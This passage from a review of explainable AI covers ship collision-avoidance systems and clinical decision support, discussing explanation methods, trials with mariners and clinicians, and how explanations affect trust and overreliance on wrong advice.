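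Yoshioka and Hashimoto also wanted to show the purpose of the controller's actions. Their first method subtracts the Q-values for sailing straight ahead from those for the chosen rudder angle, which gives a contrastive explanation with a fixed foil. At 600 seconds in one simulated encounter, the ship was turning right and the collision-avoidance value had risen. At 750 seconds it was turning left, the waypoint value had risen and the collision-avoidance value had fallen. An observer could tell that the ship was returning to its route even though this slightly increased the risk.

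The second method uses attention, a set of weights inside the actor that determine how much each ship's data counts. The weights always add up to 1, which causes a problem. Once the simulated ship had avoided every collision, an overtaking vessel received almost all the attention, although it posed little danger. To correct for this, the researchers multiply the attention by the critic's value:

Intentioni = *Q*i × Attentioni.

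A harmless ship then scores close to zero even if the actor's attention is on nothing else.

The two methods agreed at about 600 seconds but followed different trends between 200 and 500 seconds of the same encounter, so at least one of them did not fully explain the steering. Yoshioka and Hashimoto acknowledge that interpretations of the Q-value may not match the controller's intentions, and leave further evaluation to future work with experts.

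The doubt arises because the actor alone chooses the rudder angle at sea. The critic helps to train the actor, but its danger score is a separate assessment by a closely related network. Attention is part of the actor's own calculation, so it is closer to the cause of the turn, but a large weight shows only that a ship influenced the rudder angle, not in which direction. The published reward has no term for the COLREGs, so any explanation that cited a rule as the reason for this controller's turn would be invented, even if the turn complied with the rule.

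The method needs little enough computation to run in real time. The paper concludes that seafarers can understand it, but no seafarers took part in the study. The title of Osaka Metropolitan University's announcement of the journal version, *Explainable AI for ship navigation raises trust, decreases human error* (2025), claims two effects that the simulations did not measure. Hashimoto is more cautious in the announcement, where he says he thinks that explaining the basis of the system's judgements can earn the trust of maritime workers.

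### A simpler copy that runs alongside

Earlier work at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology explained a learned controller through a simpler copy, without changing the controller itself. In *Approximating a deep reinforcement learning docking agent using linear model trees*, Gjærum, Rørvik and Lekkas (2022) worked with a neural network that had learned to dock a vessel in a simulator. Such networks are too complex for anyone to read. Standard feature-attribution tools, which score how much each input contributed to an output, were either too slow for real-time use or could explain only one decision at a time.

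The copy is a linear model tree. At each branch the tree asks a question about one input, such as whether the vessel is more than 50 metres from the berth. After a few answers it arrives at a leaf, which holds a simple formula:

output = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + constant.

The *x* values are the inputs, such as the vessel's speed and its distance from the nearest obstacle, and the *w* values are weights. The formula shows which inputs raise the thrust and which lower it. The network still controls the vessel, and the tree runs in parallel to supply the attributions.

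Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining a Deep Reinforcement Learning Docking Agent Using Linear Model Trees*, made the tree that imitates the network more accurate and quicker to build, and designed separate displays for developers and seafarers. They note that people can read a small tree as a description of the whole controller, but this advantage disappears quickly as the tree grows. A tree large enough to imitate the network well may therefore be too large to read.

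The attributions are faithful to the tree, but to the network only as far as the two agree. Where they differ, the display explains the manoeuvre the tree would have made. Both run at the same time, so the system could continuously compare their outputs and withhold the explanation when they differ too much. This check would catch only some errors, because the tree and the network can compute the same thrust in different ways.

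If the tree imitates the network closely enough to explain it, the vessel could use the tree to steer, and the explanations would then be exact. A tree that isn't good enough to steer gives its least reliable explanations when the network does something the tree can't reproduce. A shipping company would need to know how much performance it gives up by using the tree instead of the network. For docking the loss might be acceptable, since the vessel moves slowly and can often stop.

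An attribution also has the same limits for an officer as the single feature in Jirak and colleagues' survey. It is more useful to a developer trying to find out why a vessel keeps stopping short of the quay.

### Citing the rule

Software can also reason with the COLREGs directly. Zhang and colleagues cite an analysis of 513 collisions in which breaches of these rules were the largest contributing factor, so a system that names the rule gives officers information that matters to them. In *Logic Programming for Developing an Interactive Explainable Naval Decision Support System*, El-Mihoub, Tholen and colleagues write the rules in Prolog, a programming language that derives conclusions from facts. On the crossing watch, the facts would be that both ships are power-driven, the cargo ship is to starboard, and their paths cross at close range. The program would conclude that this is a crossing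 under Rule 15 and the officer must give way.

The software records the facts it has used and turns them into sentences. Users can choose a summary that cites the rule, a more detailed account or the full list of facts. They can also try "what if" variations. Of all these methods, this one comes closest to being faithful by construction, because the listed facts are the ones that led to the conclusion.

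The sentences around the facts can still be wrong, because programmers write them separately. In the paper's printed code, the crossing summary requires a ship approaching from another's starboard side to give way, which reverses Rule 15. A sample summary elsewhere in the paper is correct, so this may be only a printing error. In a second sample, the ship is correctly told to give way, but the reason given is that the other vessel is on its port side, which would normally make it the stand-on ship. The list of facts beneath that summary has the positions the other way round. An officer who knew the rules would stop trusting the system at that point, even though its decision was right.

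El-Mihoub and colleagues report that their software correctly identified all 101 pairs of encounters in a standard test set. This result does not cover the wording of the explanations. It also depends on how far off the bow another ship can be and still count as dead ahead, which the COLREGs leave open. Navigators commonly use 10 degrees on either side, while the creators of the test set used 5. The researchers tried a range of angles and got the best results at about 7 to 9 degrees. They chose the angle using the same encounters on which they report accuracy, so the score would probably be lower on new ones. A ship 8 degrees off the bow could be classed as either head-on or crossing, so the display should show the angle along with the rule.

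Fuzzy logic handles borderline encounters by letting a ship count as partly head-on and partly crossing. Zhang and colleagues describe a system that uses fuzzy logic to turn distance, relative speed and manoeuvrability into an "avoidance degree", such as "strongly avoid" or "slightly adjust", with a level of confidence. These labels are easy to understand and come directly from the calculation, but they describe the urgency of the action better than the reason for it.

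### Reasons written by a language model

Several teams have recently tried language models as navigation advisers. *Navigation-GPT* (2025) builds a system around a language model that calls on other navigation software and is further trained to recommend manoeuvres under the COLREGs. *CORALL* gives a model navigation data and risk figures, which the model uses to identify the type of encounter, make a decision and write an explanation. Its developers tested it on the 22 Imazu problems, a standard set of difficult encounters. *Are LLMs Ready for COLREGs?* tests ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Claude on five encounters with several vessels, varying how much detail the models receive.

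A model that steers well on such tests may still give reasons other than the ones that led to its manoeuvres. A language model writes an explanation as it writes any other text, by generating words that fit what came before, so the sentence "I turned to starboard because the tanker has right of way" need not match whatever led to the turn. The explanation is likely to be fluent whether or not it matches.

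Designers can limit the damage by restricting what the model decides. In *Foundation models on the bridge*, Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025) use a model that interprets both images and text, but only between an alert and a remote operator taking over. Conventional software first plots a few short, numbered paths through safe water on the camera image. The model picks one or holds the vessel in place, and gives a brief reason. The operator can override it at any time with a joystick. The team tested the system on 40 harbour scenes and in one trial on the water. Models that answered in under ten seconds kept most of the slower models' understanding.

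This design can use the model to mention things the other methods can't, such as a flag that marks divers in the water or smoke from a burning boat. Cost tables and lists of facts about course and speed don't include these. If the model recognises the flag and gives it as a reason, an operator can look at the same picture and check within a second or two whether the reason is true, though it may still not be what drove the choice.

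For ordinary encounters, it would be safer for a planner to make the decision and for the language model only to put the planner's costs into words or answer questions about them. Software could then check every number in the text against the planner's figures before showing it. Jose and colleagues suggest conversational software of this general type as future work, so that supervisors can ask about manoeuvres in more depth.

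### When the input is wrong

An explanation can report the planner's reasoning faithfully and still mislead the officer if the planner's data are wrong. Suppose the cargo ship in the earlier example, which agreed by radio to slow down, is now making 8 knots while the system still assumes 16. The contrastive explanation will again compare a CPA of 1.5 miles after the turn with 0.5 miles on the present course. The true figures are about 0.5 miles after the turn and 1.2 miles on the present course, so the explanation supports a turn that the officer should not make.

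The other methods would fail in their own ways:

| Method | What the officer would probably see |
|---|---|
| Learned controller with danger scores | A high danger score for the cargo ship |
| Feature attribution | The cargo ship's position or speed as the main influence, with no sign that the speed is wrong |
| Rule citation | A crossing under Rule 15, with the duty to give way; the list of facts may show the 16 knots |
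| Language model | A fluent paragraph that repeats the 16 knots or leaves the speed out |

Each of these displays would look the same as one based on good data. Jose and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming perfect knowledge of the other ships' positions. El-Mihoub and colleagues used complete and consistent data from AIS messages alone. However, *Explainable AI for Safe Navigation*, a page by DFKI, the German research centre that built the system, describes a demonstrator that combines several sensors. A second sensor such as radar would help here, because it would soon show that the ship had slowed.

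A planner that simulates its options could also calculate how wrong the input would have to be before the advice changed. On the crossing watch, the 30-degree turn gives a wider CPA than holding course only if the cargo ship is making more than about 9.5 knots. The display could add that condition to the comparison: "Turn 1.5 miles, hold course 0.5 miles; the turn is better only if the other ship is making more than 9.5 knots." An officer who has just heard the other ship agree to slow down would know at once what was wrong with the advice. The planner can find the figure by rerunning its simulation with different speeds, and the officer has only one number to compare with the radar.

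The condition covers only errors that the designer thought of, such as a wrong speed or course. Neither it nor any of the other methods can warn of a ship that no sensor has detected.

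## Tests of explanations with mariners

An officer may gain nothing from a planner's explanation even when it is faithful and timely. Finding out whether an explanation helps requires a trial with mariners, and the result depends partly on what the researchers measure. In *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, Bhaskara reviews studies of how autonomous systems affect the people who work with them. These studies measure operators' performance, response time, situation awareness and workload, and how usable they find the system. Trials with mariners measure much the same things and often add a questionnaire on trust.

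### What researchers measure

In Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), researchers stop the simulator without warning, blank the screens and ask the officer about the traffic, then compare the answers with the simulator's record. On the crossing watch, a first-level question might be where the fishing boat lies, a second-level question which ship has to give way, and a third-level question how far off the cargo ship will pass after the turn. Seaways' *Bridging the gap*, an article for mariners, likewise gives predicting collision risk as an example of the third level.

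SAGAT relies on memory, which can distort the scores in both directions. An officer who reads the closest point of approach (CPA) off the display whenever it matters may have no figure in mind when the screen goes dark, and so score badly despite navigating well. An officer whose display shows where every ship will be in ten minutes only has to remember the display to answer the third-level question. If the cargo ship then alters course to give the nets more room, the system's prediction will be wrong, and so will the officer's. A trial of such a display therefore needs some encounters in which the system predicts wrongly.

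Many researchers measure workload with NASA's Task Load Index, in which people rate the mental, physical and time demands of a task, their effort, their frustration and how well they think they did. People usually give these ratings after the task, so a single rating may cover ten quiet minutes and one frantic one. They also fill in questionnaires on trust and explanation quality at the end, rating how far they agree with statements such as "the system is reliable".

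Researchers can also record officers' decisions, such as whether they accept or decline a manoeuvre, as Jose and colleagues did with four officers. Of these measures, only recorded decisions can yield rates of appropriate reliance, and only if some of the advice is wrong.

### Layers on a simulator screen

In *Decision Transparency for enhanced human-machine collaboration for autonomous ships*, Madsen, Brandsæter and Aarset (2023) examined whether mariners could understand a system's suggested route from the traffic alone. A mock-up system drew the route on an electronic chart, either as a manoeuvre or as an instruction to keep course and speed, and gave no reasons. Seven deck-officer students, each with at least two years at sea, took part in a simulator. The researchers then asked them how trustworthy and interpretable the system was, and how to improve it. Seven students can identify what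 confuses them, but such a small group provides little evidence about whether a route without reasons leads to worse decisions.

Van de Merwe and colleagues' 2024 experiment, part of *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, varied the amount of information on the display and the complexity of the traffic. Five navigators helped develop the interface in workshops, and 34 took part in the experiment. The layers of information affected awareness and task performance but not mental workload. Jirak and colleagues conclude from the experiment that transparency can improve seafarers' awareness, but that the effect may depend on how complex the traffic is and how much of its reasoning the system shows.

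More complex traffic could make the layers either more or less useful. With only the cargo ship and the fishing boat around, an experienced officer already understands most of what the layers would show, so they add little. With ten ships around, the officer has more to gain, but the layers hold five times as many entries. A trial that used only one level of traffic could find a benefit or miss it, depending on the level the researchers chose.

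The lack of an effect on workload is encouraging, but a study of 34 people could easily miss a small effect. Officers can also keep their workload steady by ignoring whatever they have no time to read, in which case the ratings would stay the same while part of the display went unused.

Madsen and colleagues later built layers from labels, diagrams and simulations, and tested them in a simulator with nautical students and licensed navigators. The researchers measured awareness with SAGAT and asked about satisfaction. Participants preferred the layers that supported the third level of awareness, the prediction of what comes next. This agrees with what the Swedish navigators said about the "play ahead" function. Awareness did not improve uniformly across the three levels. In a presentation of the work, *Human Centred Design in Autonomous Collision Avoidance*, Madsen (2024) lists better performance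 and better third-level awareness with the layers, and names the system's own projection as the most important item to show.

Preference and third-level scores are both weak grounds for choosing a display. People tend to like a simulation that shows everything working out, and the scores may partly reflect how well they remembered it. The tendency towards passive decisions is the worrying result. A supervisor who lets a sound manoeuvre run its course is doing the job properly, so passivity does no harm until the system makes a mistake. The harm depends on how often that happens and whether the supervisor would otherwise have noticed, so it can't be judged from a count of interventions alone.

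In research on self-driving cars, explanations also improved understanding more consistently than attitudes. Ranjan, Kulkarni and Musharraf (2025), in *Potential of explanations in enhancing trust*, reviewed experiments with these cars to see what ship designers could learn from them. Explanations significantly improved understanding in every case. They generally raised trust, though not always significantly, and lowered anxiety in most cases. The gain in understanding is more useful to an officer with a duty to intervene, since lower anxiety is only welcome if the system is reliable.

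### Explaining why a ship looks odd

Some operators ashore monitor ships they do not control. Software may flag a ship as an anomaly because it has stopped in a traffic lane or left its usual route, and the operator decides whether to call the ship, alert someone else or do nothing. The Antwerp survey described below cites an exploratory study by Östman, Franke and Svenson, *Explaining anomalies at sea* (2025), which tested textual explanations and human performance in maritime surveillance.

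An explanation of an anomaly needs a different comparison from an explanation of a turn. The operator wants to know why the software flagged this ship and not the forty others on the screen, so the comparison is with normal traffic. An invented example might read, "Slowed from 14 to 3 knots outside any anchorage; ships of this type usually pass here at 12 to 15." The operator can check that against the ship's track in a few seconds. Text also seems better suited to a desk ashore than to a dark bridge, although operators in busy areas already have plenty to read. Vessel traffic service operators, who inform merchant ships near ports and in crowded waters, have to piece together a large amount of information. *Evaluation of a Digital Assistant Concept for Vessel Traffic Service Operators* (Praetorius, Lundberg and colleagues, 2025) evaluates an assistant designed for them.

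A trial should count separately how often operators chase harmless ships and how often they dismiss dangerous ones. Explanations can affect both errors, but only for ships that the software has flagged. If the software misses a smuggler who behaves like everyone else, there is no alert to explain, and a trial built only from alerts will not include that failure.

### The Antwerp survey

*Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (Jirak and colleagues, 2026) reports the survey whose design the team had published a year earlier. They recruited students, professionals and alumni through the Antwerp Maritime Academy, and first tried the questions on ten working seafarers. They called the software a "maritime assistant" because the term "explainable AI" might have put people off.

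Each respondent played a ship's master who arrives on the bridge late because the officer of the watch put off calling about an unclear close encounter. The respondent saw a chart image and an AIS image, and wrote down what they noticed, what worried them and what they would do. The same scene then reappeared with the assistant's decision and importance scores for speed and rudder. The first scenario was a clear encounter. The second added four ships, a fishing boat and a buoy, which made the right action less obvious. After each scenario, respondents filled in the same questionnaires on trust and the explanations.

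Between December 2025 and mid-April 2026, 166 people opened the survey and 66 finished it. About half of those 66 were captains or officers of the watch, and 31 of the 62 who gave their experience had spent more than six years at sea. Most of the people who did not finish gave up within ten minutes, so Jirak and colleagues doubt that tiredness was the main reason and suspect that still images failed to hold people's interest. If sceptics were more likely to leave, the remaining answers are too favourable.

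**Trust.** Respondents rated 11 statements about the assistant from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The median was 2 for unfavourable statements, such as that the assistant was deceptive, and 3 for favourable ones, so respondents did not distrust the assistant but were not convinced by it. Their trust was almost the same after the clear scenario and the ambiguous one (p = 0.936). With 66 people answering twice, this result rules out a large average shift, but not one of up to about a quarter of a standard deviation in either direction. Trust did not differ significantly by age or sea experience, although the difference between age groups was close to significant in the ambiguous scenario (p = 0.062).

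According to the paper, the researchers reversed the six favourable statements so that a higher score would always mean more trust. But reversing those statements would make a high score mean less trust, so either the description or the scoring is wrong. The comparison between scenarios still holds because the researchers scored both alike, but the average trust score is hard to interpret.

**Explanation quality.** The second questionnaire had eight statements, adapted from a scale by Hoffman and others. Researchers check whether such statements measure one thing by calculating Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 when people's answers to all of them rise and fall together. For *k* statements with similar variances and an average correlation of *r* between any two,

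α ≈ *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

Many researchers look for an alpha of at least 0.7. Alpha was 0.633 after the first scenario and 0.609 after the second, which by this formula implies an average correlation of only about 0.17 between statements. The trust questionnaire had alphas above 0.9, which imply an average correlation of about 0.5. A further analysis found three separate factors behind the eight answers, so a single total for "explanation quality" would mix different things.

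Even the low alpha may overstate how consistent the answers were, because Jirak and colleagues reversed two of the statements after finding that the answers to them ran against the rest, which raises alpha. One was "If my own view differed, I would override the assistant." After the reversal, respondents who were ready to override the assistant scored lower. But a shipping company that wants appropriate reliance should want officers to be ready to override it, at least those whose own view is usually right.

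Responses to the individual statements are easier to interpret than the total. Respondents disagreed that they had trouble understanding the assistant's output, with an average of 1.7 out of 5. They also tended to disagree that it had changed what they intended to do, with a median of 2, though slightly less so in the ambiguous scenario. Their own first answers and the assistant's had generally matched the correct interpretation, supplied by a sea captain, so they had little reason to change their plans. The low rating is therefore not good evidence that they were judging the assistant's output independently.

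In their open answers, respondents thought the assistant could save time, help build a picture of the traffic and give young officers confidence. Overreliance was a central concern, especially among junior officers. One respondent wrote that "the OOW [officer of the watch] would stop thinking by himself", and another that junior officers would no longer learn to judge traffic. Respondents also mentioned failed sensors, jammed or falsified GPS signals, extra alarms, and traffic in which one encounter leads straight into the next.

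These worries come from people who know the work, and they closely match the failures on the Royal Majesty. They are still predictions, because nobody in the survey had the chance to over-rely on anything. Loss of skill is even harder to observe and would require a trial that followed officers for months and then tested them with the assistant switched off.

### Why an assistant that is always right cannot test calibration

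A test of calibration needs a system whose capability varies, but the Antwerp assistant gave the correct decision every time because the researchers chose to leave out deceptive behaviour. An officer who followed all its advice without looking at it would have accepted every decision, and so would one who checked everything and rejected whatever was wrong, so the test could not have distinguished them.

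| | Correct decisions if the advice is right 8 times out of 8 | Correct decisions if it is right 6 times out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Follows all advice | 8 | 6 |
| Checks, and rejects wrong advice | 8 | 8 |

With perfect advice, the two officers look identical. The rate of relative self-reliance can't be calculated, because there was no wrong advice to resist. The steady trust across the two scenarios is ambiguous for the same reason. An officer who recognised that the assistant was equally good in both scenarios would report the same trust each time, and so would one who paid no attention.

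The survey also had no group that saw the assistant's advice without the explanation. One of its research questions was how far explainability affects satisfaction, trust and willingness to adopt such systems. Answering it would require comparing people who received advice with reasons and people who received the same advice alone. The respondents' first answers don't provide that comparison, because they gave them before seeing the assistant. If someone's view changed afterwards, the cause might have been the advice, the importance scores or a second look at the picture.

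A better trial would split the officers into two groups, show explanations to only one, and give both some wrong advice. But if one piece of advice in four is wrong, officers soon become suspicious and check far more than they would on a real ship, where a good system might err once in a hundred encounters. If each officer instead gets only one wrong piece of advice, researchers would need about 80 officers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting that explanations raise the share who reject the wrong advice from 60% to 80%. The total of 160 is well over twice the number who finished the Antwerp survey.

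Researchers also have to choose what kind of wrong advice to give. Advice to turn towards a ship in plain sight tests very little. More useful errors have causes that occur at sea, such as an old AIS report or another ship that does something unexpected. *Navigator Responses to Safety Challenges in Autonomous Maritime Systems* studied the awareness, decisions and trust of seven experienced navigators in a simulator as they dealt with a vessel that departed from normal behaviour. A trial of explanations could use the same kind of encounter. The system would wrongly predict that the other ship will hold its course and explain its advice on that basis, and the researchers could see which officers noticed the error in time.

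### Always, on request or when the officer seems to need it

Researchers have tested what explanations should show far more than when they should appear. A designer can keep the explanation on screen all the time, let the officer call it up, or have the software decide when to show it based on the officer's condition.

Displays that are always visible have the most evidence behind them, mainly because they are the simplest to test. Van de Merwe's 34 navigators reported no clear increase in workload, but ratings from Jose and colleagues' four officers suggested one. The larger experiment deserves more weight, although its participants supervised a ship in a simulator, without the phone calls and paperwork of a real watch. Several Antwerp respondents expected an assistant on the bridge to cause overload and distraction. One advantage of a permanent display is that it reaches officers who don't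 suspect a problem.

The evidence on explanations given on request consists mostly of comments from trials designed for other purposes, such as Jose and colleagues' trial with four officers. None of it shows that officers open an explanation when the advice is wrong. Researchers could test this fairly easily, because the software can log every request. They would compare how often officers asked for reasons before accepting good advice and before accepting bad advice. If the two rates were equal, the option to ask would be doing little to protect anyone.

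Another approach to timing is to make the officer decide before seeing the advice. Jirak and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) in which similar designs, which force people to think before accepting an answer, reduced overreliance. Respondents in the Antwerp survey also decided first, but since all of them did, there is no comparison to show whether the order made a difference. On the crossing watch, the officer would have about seven spare minutes and could spend the first working out a manoeuvre before the advice appears. In a close-quarters emergency, withholding advice for a minute would be indefensible, so the system would need a time cut-off below which it shows the advice at once.

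Zhang and colleagues propose adaptive displays that might estimate the operator's state from measurements of brain activity. They drew this framework from a review of 100 studies, and its benefits on a bridge or in a remote operations centre are still only predicted. According to the same review, automation works best when it is predictable, which is the main objection to a display whose contents appear and disappear.

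Even a good detector would often report overload wrongly, because overload is rare. As an invented example, suppose an officer is overloaded for 5 minutes of a four-hour watch, and the detector reports overload during 90% of that time and during 10% of the remaining 235 minutes. The display would then be in its reduced form for about 28 minutes, and the officer would be coping well for nearly 24 of them. A stricter detector would give fewer false reports but miss more of the real overload.

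A display could adapt to the traffic instead of the person. For example, it might show all the layers while the time to the closest point of approach (TCPA) is more than ten minutes. Below that, it would show only the ship to avoid, the action and the latest moment to take it. Any disagreement between radar and AIS would always be visible. This rule would ignore how tired the officer is, and ten minutes might be the wrong limit for a large tanker. But the officer could learn the rule in training and would know why a line had disappeared, and researchers could test it against a fixed display using the same encounters.

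## Medicine: explanations a clinician can check against the patient

Clinicians usually have more time than a ship's officer avoiding a collision, and more ways to check advice. Suppose a 70-year-old man is admitted to hospital struggling to breathe, and software that reads his chest X-ray puts the probability of pneumonia at 80%. The doctor can ask how long he has been coughing, listen to his chest, order blood tests, or ask a radiologist to look at the image. If he is no better after two days of antibiotics, the doctor can reconsider the diagnosis. Most of this evidence doesn't depend on the software, so an explanation helps mainly by giving the doctor specific claims to check against it.

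The doctor is also personally answerable for this patient. If the treatment goes wrong, a court or medical board may ask for the doctor's reasons, and the patient or his family may ask before then. In *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI* (2025), nine of 20 health professionals said they would have more confidence in a recommendation, especially an unfamiliar one, if it came with its rationale. They thought the rationale would also help them discuss the decision with the patient. One professional wanted to see the risk of bleeding weighed against the effects on weight and blood pressure when a patient is choosing an antidepressant.

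It is less certain whether clinicians would pass such reasons on to patients. *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems* (Van Dort, Engelsma and colleagues, 2026) reviews 16 studies of hospital staff who had used or tried systems with explanations. In three of them, staff thought explanations could help them tell patients about risks. But dietitians who already used a tool that predicts malnutrition did not mention its score to patients, and a doctor in a German study foresaw a problem if a patient learned that the software had recommended something different.

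### What clinicians ask for

Mingels, Piehl and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, interviewed eight Dutch clinicians and eight people who develop AI for health care or help to introduce it. Both groups wanted clinicians to be able to compare their patient with the patients in the training data. To do that, clinicians need to know where the data came from, how many patients they cover in total and of each kind, and whom the developers left out. One clinician asked whether a model trained only on patients at one lymph-node stage would still suit a patient whose cancer had reached the next.

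Mingels and colleagues mention a breast-cancer tool that developers built to estimate the risk of recurrence in patients who had finished treatment. People used it to choose the first treatment instead, and its advice was inadequate. Explaining each estimate would probably not have revealed the mistake, because the model was working as its developers intended.

Clinicians also wanted performance figures they could use. Developers often report the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than one without it. Sensitivity is the share of sick patients a model flags, and specificity is the share of healthy patients it does not flag. One clinician pointed out that a model with an AUC of 0.88 can still have the wrong balance between the two for a particular question.

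How likely an alert is to be right also depends on how common the disease is. Suppose an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, has a hypothetical sensitivity of 80% and specificity of 90%. On a ward where 5% of patients have sepsis, the software would give 40 correct alerts and 95 false ones per 1,000 patients, so an alert would be right 30% of the time. In an intensive-care unit where 30% have it, the same software would give 240 correct alerts and 70 false ones, so an alert would be right 77% of the time. The findings behind the alert, such as a fast pulse and a high temperature, could be identical in both places, so a doctor could not judge from a list of them alone how seriously to take the alert.

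The AI experts also wanted clinicians to see an uncertainty band, so they would notice when a patient was unusual for the model. Warnings were more controversial. Some experts wanted the software to refuse to make predictions for patients outside its intended population. Several clinicians objected, and one argued that some people in their sixties function like people over 70, so a clinician should decide whether the model applies. Others expected nobody to read pop-up warnings.

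Clinicians also want to know which findings drove the output, mostly so that they can check it. Nine of the 16 studies that Van Dort and colleagues reviewed report this use. In two, participants said they were interested only in the model's output, not in the model itself. A doctor in one of the two wanted to know which values to look at and why. But many staff could not read the explanations. Several studies used SHAP, a form of feature attribution that gives each input a positive or negative share of the prediction, and participants in four of them had trouble with its plots or values. One said, "I am not a mathematician." Staff preferred simple bar charts, similar findings grouped together, and risks in whole percentages.

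Staff also trusted explanations more when the listed factors matched what they already knew. A participant in a Swiss study said that if the system kept citing an unfamiliar biomarker, it would be hard to tell whether the system was producing nonsense or clinicians had missed something. Clinicians could check this against published evidence about the biomarker, but not from the explanation itself. *Clearing the Air* (Oltmans, 2023) found that lung specialists also wanted explanations that resembled human judgement, with a suitable level of detail.

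Asking for explanations that resemble human judgement is risky, because a wrong output can come with familiar reasons. Clinicians may also misjudge how much they understand. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, cite a study in which 27 ophthalmologists looked at six types of explanation and often overestimated their own understanding. Interviews can therefore establish what clinicians will look for, but only experiments can show whether it protects them from errors.

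### When the model is wrong

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations protect clinicians from being misled by a biased model. The 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read short cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, like the man in the opening example. Each case gave the patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray. For each patient, participants judged the likelihood of three possible causes: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term lung disease).

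Participants' baseline accuracy, measured on two cases without AI, was 73.0%. Six more cases included AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a systematically biased one. About half of the participants, chosen at random, also saw image-based explanations of the predictions. The table shows the change from baseline in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| | Predictions alone | Predictions with explanations |
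|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased model, explanations recovered 2.3 points of the lost accuracy, but the interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so they may have done slight harm or recovered more than half of the loss. Either way, clinicians who saw the biased model with explanations did clearly worse than they had without any AI. On the central estimates, a hospital using predictions with explanations would lose accuracy overall if more than about a third of the predictions came from the biased model. Participants worked from written cases and could not examine the patient or wait for another test, so the losses at a bedside could be smaller, though a busy night might make them larger.

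Wrong advice can have an even larger effect on image readers. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust in the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Real systems should be wrong less often, which may make their errors harder to catch.

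This casts doubt on the idea that explanations mainly help beginners. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (2026), a senior nurse thought that junior staff needed explanations more than senior staff did, and a senior doctor said they would rethink if given a plausible explanation. But junior staff, like the novices who judged insect photographs in Nourani and colleagues' experiment, have the least knowledge to tell a plausible explanation from a correct one.

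Ud Din and colleagues reviewed research published up to November 2025 on explanations of medical images. They found 51 studies in which clinicians judged the explanations. They then counted the results of the studies that used a dedicated measure, treating a result as positive if explanations improved the outcome.

| Outcome | Studies that measured it | Positive results |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 |
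| Trust | 33 | 24 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 |
| Safety when the model is wrong | 6 | 2 |

The studies were mostly small, with a median of ten clinicians, and the reviewers rated about 60% of them at high risk of bias. The 23 positive results on decisions are also weaker than they look. In one, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans alone, then with an AI prediction, and finally with a heatmap as well, which marked the parts of the image that most influenced the model. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant, and 31% of the changes of mind that the explanations prompted were wrong. The review counts the study in favour of explanations, although the prediction produced nearly all of the gain.

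In another of the larger studies, an experiment on breast cancer, 28 clinicians found the software harder to understand as researchers added more explanation, and their diagnoses became less accurate than with the simplest version. Outside the laboratory, Ud Din and colleagues report that 45 emergency physicians who used a model with heatmaps to read chest X-rays during the COVID-19 pandemic did not change their diagnoses, although the model was accurate. However, a study in three centres found significantly better grading of narrowed neck arteries, so results may depend heavily on the clinical task.

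Only a few experiments looked directly at wrong advice. In one, 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions on mammograms, and neither heatmaps nor heatmaps with numerical details reduced their reliance on incorrect suggestions. Ud Din and colleagues left this experiment out of their main count because people had designed the explanations by hand. They also report that in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues, 2025), ten clinicians complied with the model 86% of the time, even when the researchers had deliberately chosen cases it got wrong. Bergomi and colleagues use "white box paradox" for the danger that a persuasive explanation creates trust in a wrong answer.

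Some studies have found that explanations help. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (2024), radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays and, as the title reports, did better with explanations. Only seven of the images contained a lesion, so each radiologist had few chances to miss one. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) also found a benefit, but the advice was always correct. Like the Antwerp survey of seafarers, the study therefore can't show whether explanations made anyone too trusting.

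Ud Din and colleagues are more hopeful about explanations that show similar cases or give reasons on both sides. In one experiment with 16 participants, seeing similar past cases raised diagnostic accuracy from 78.8% to 80.9%. In another, ten participants saw arguments for and against a diagnosis, and their accuracy improved and their trust matched the system's performance more closely. Such designs make clinicians compare possibilities, whereas they can accept a heatmap without doing so. The study the reviewers rated strongest in this group had 118 participants and compared heatmaps with altered images that would change the model's answer. The altered images scored higher on understanding, trust and satisfaction, but the participants were not medical experts, so the evidence for preferring examples to heatmaps in clinical work comes from small experiments.

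### Validation or explanation

In 2021, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* that these methods can't justify a decision about a single patient. Suppose a heatmap highlights the lower part of the right lung on the breathless man's X-ray. The heatmap shows where the model found useful information, but not what it found there. The model may have responded to the white patch that a doctor would call pneumonia, to the edge of the heart, or to a texture that no person would notice. The doctor will tend to assume it was the patch, because a doctor would look for that.

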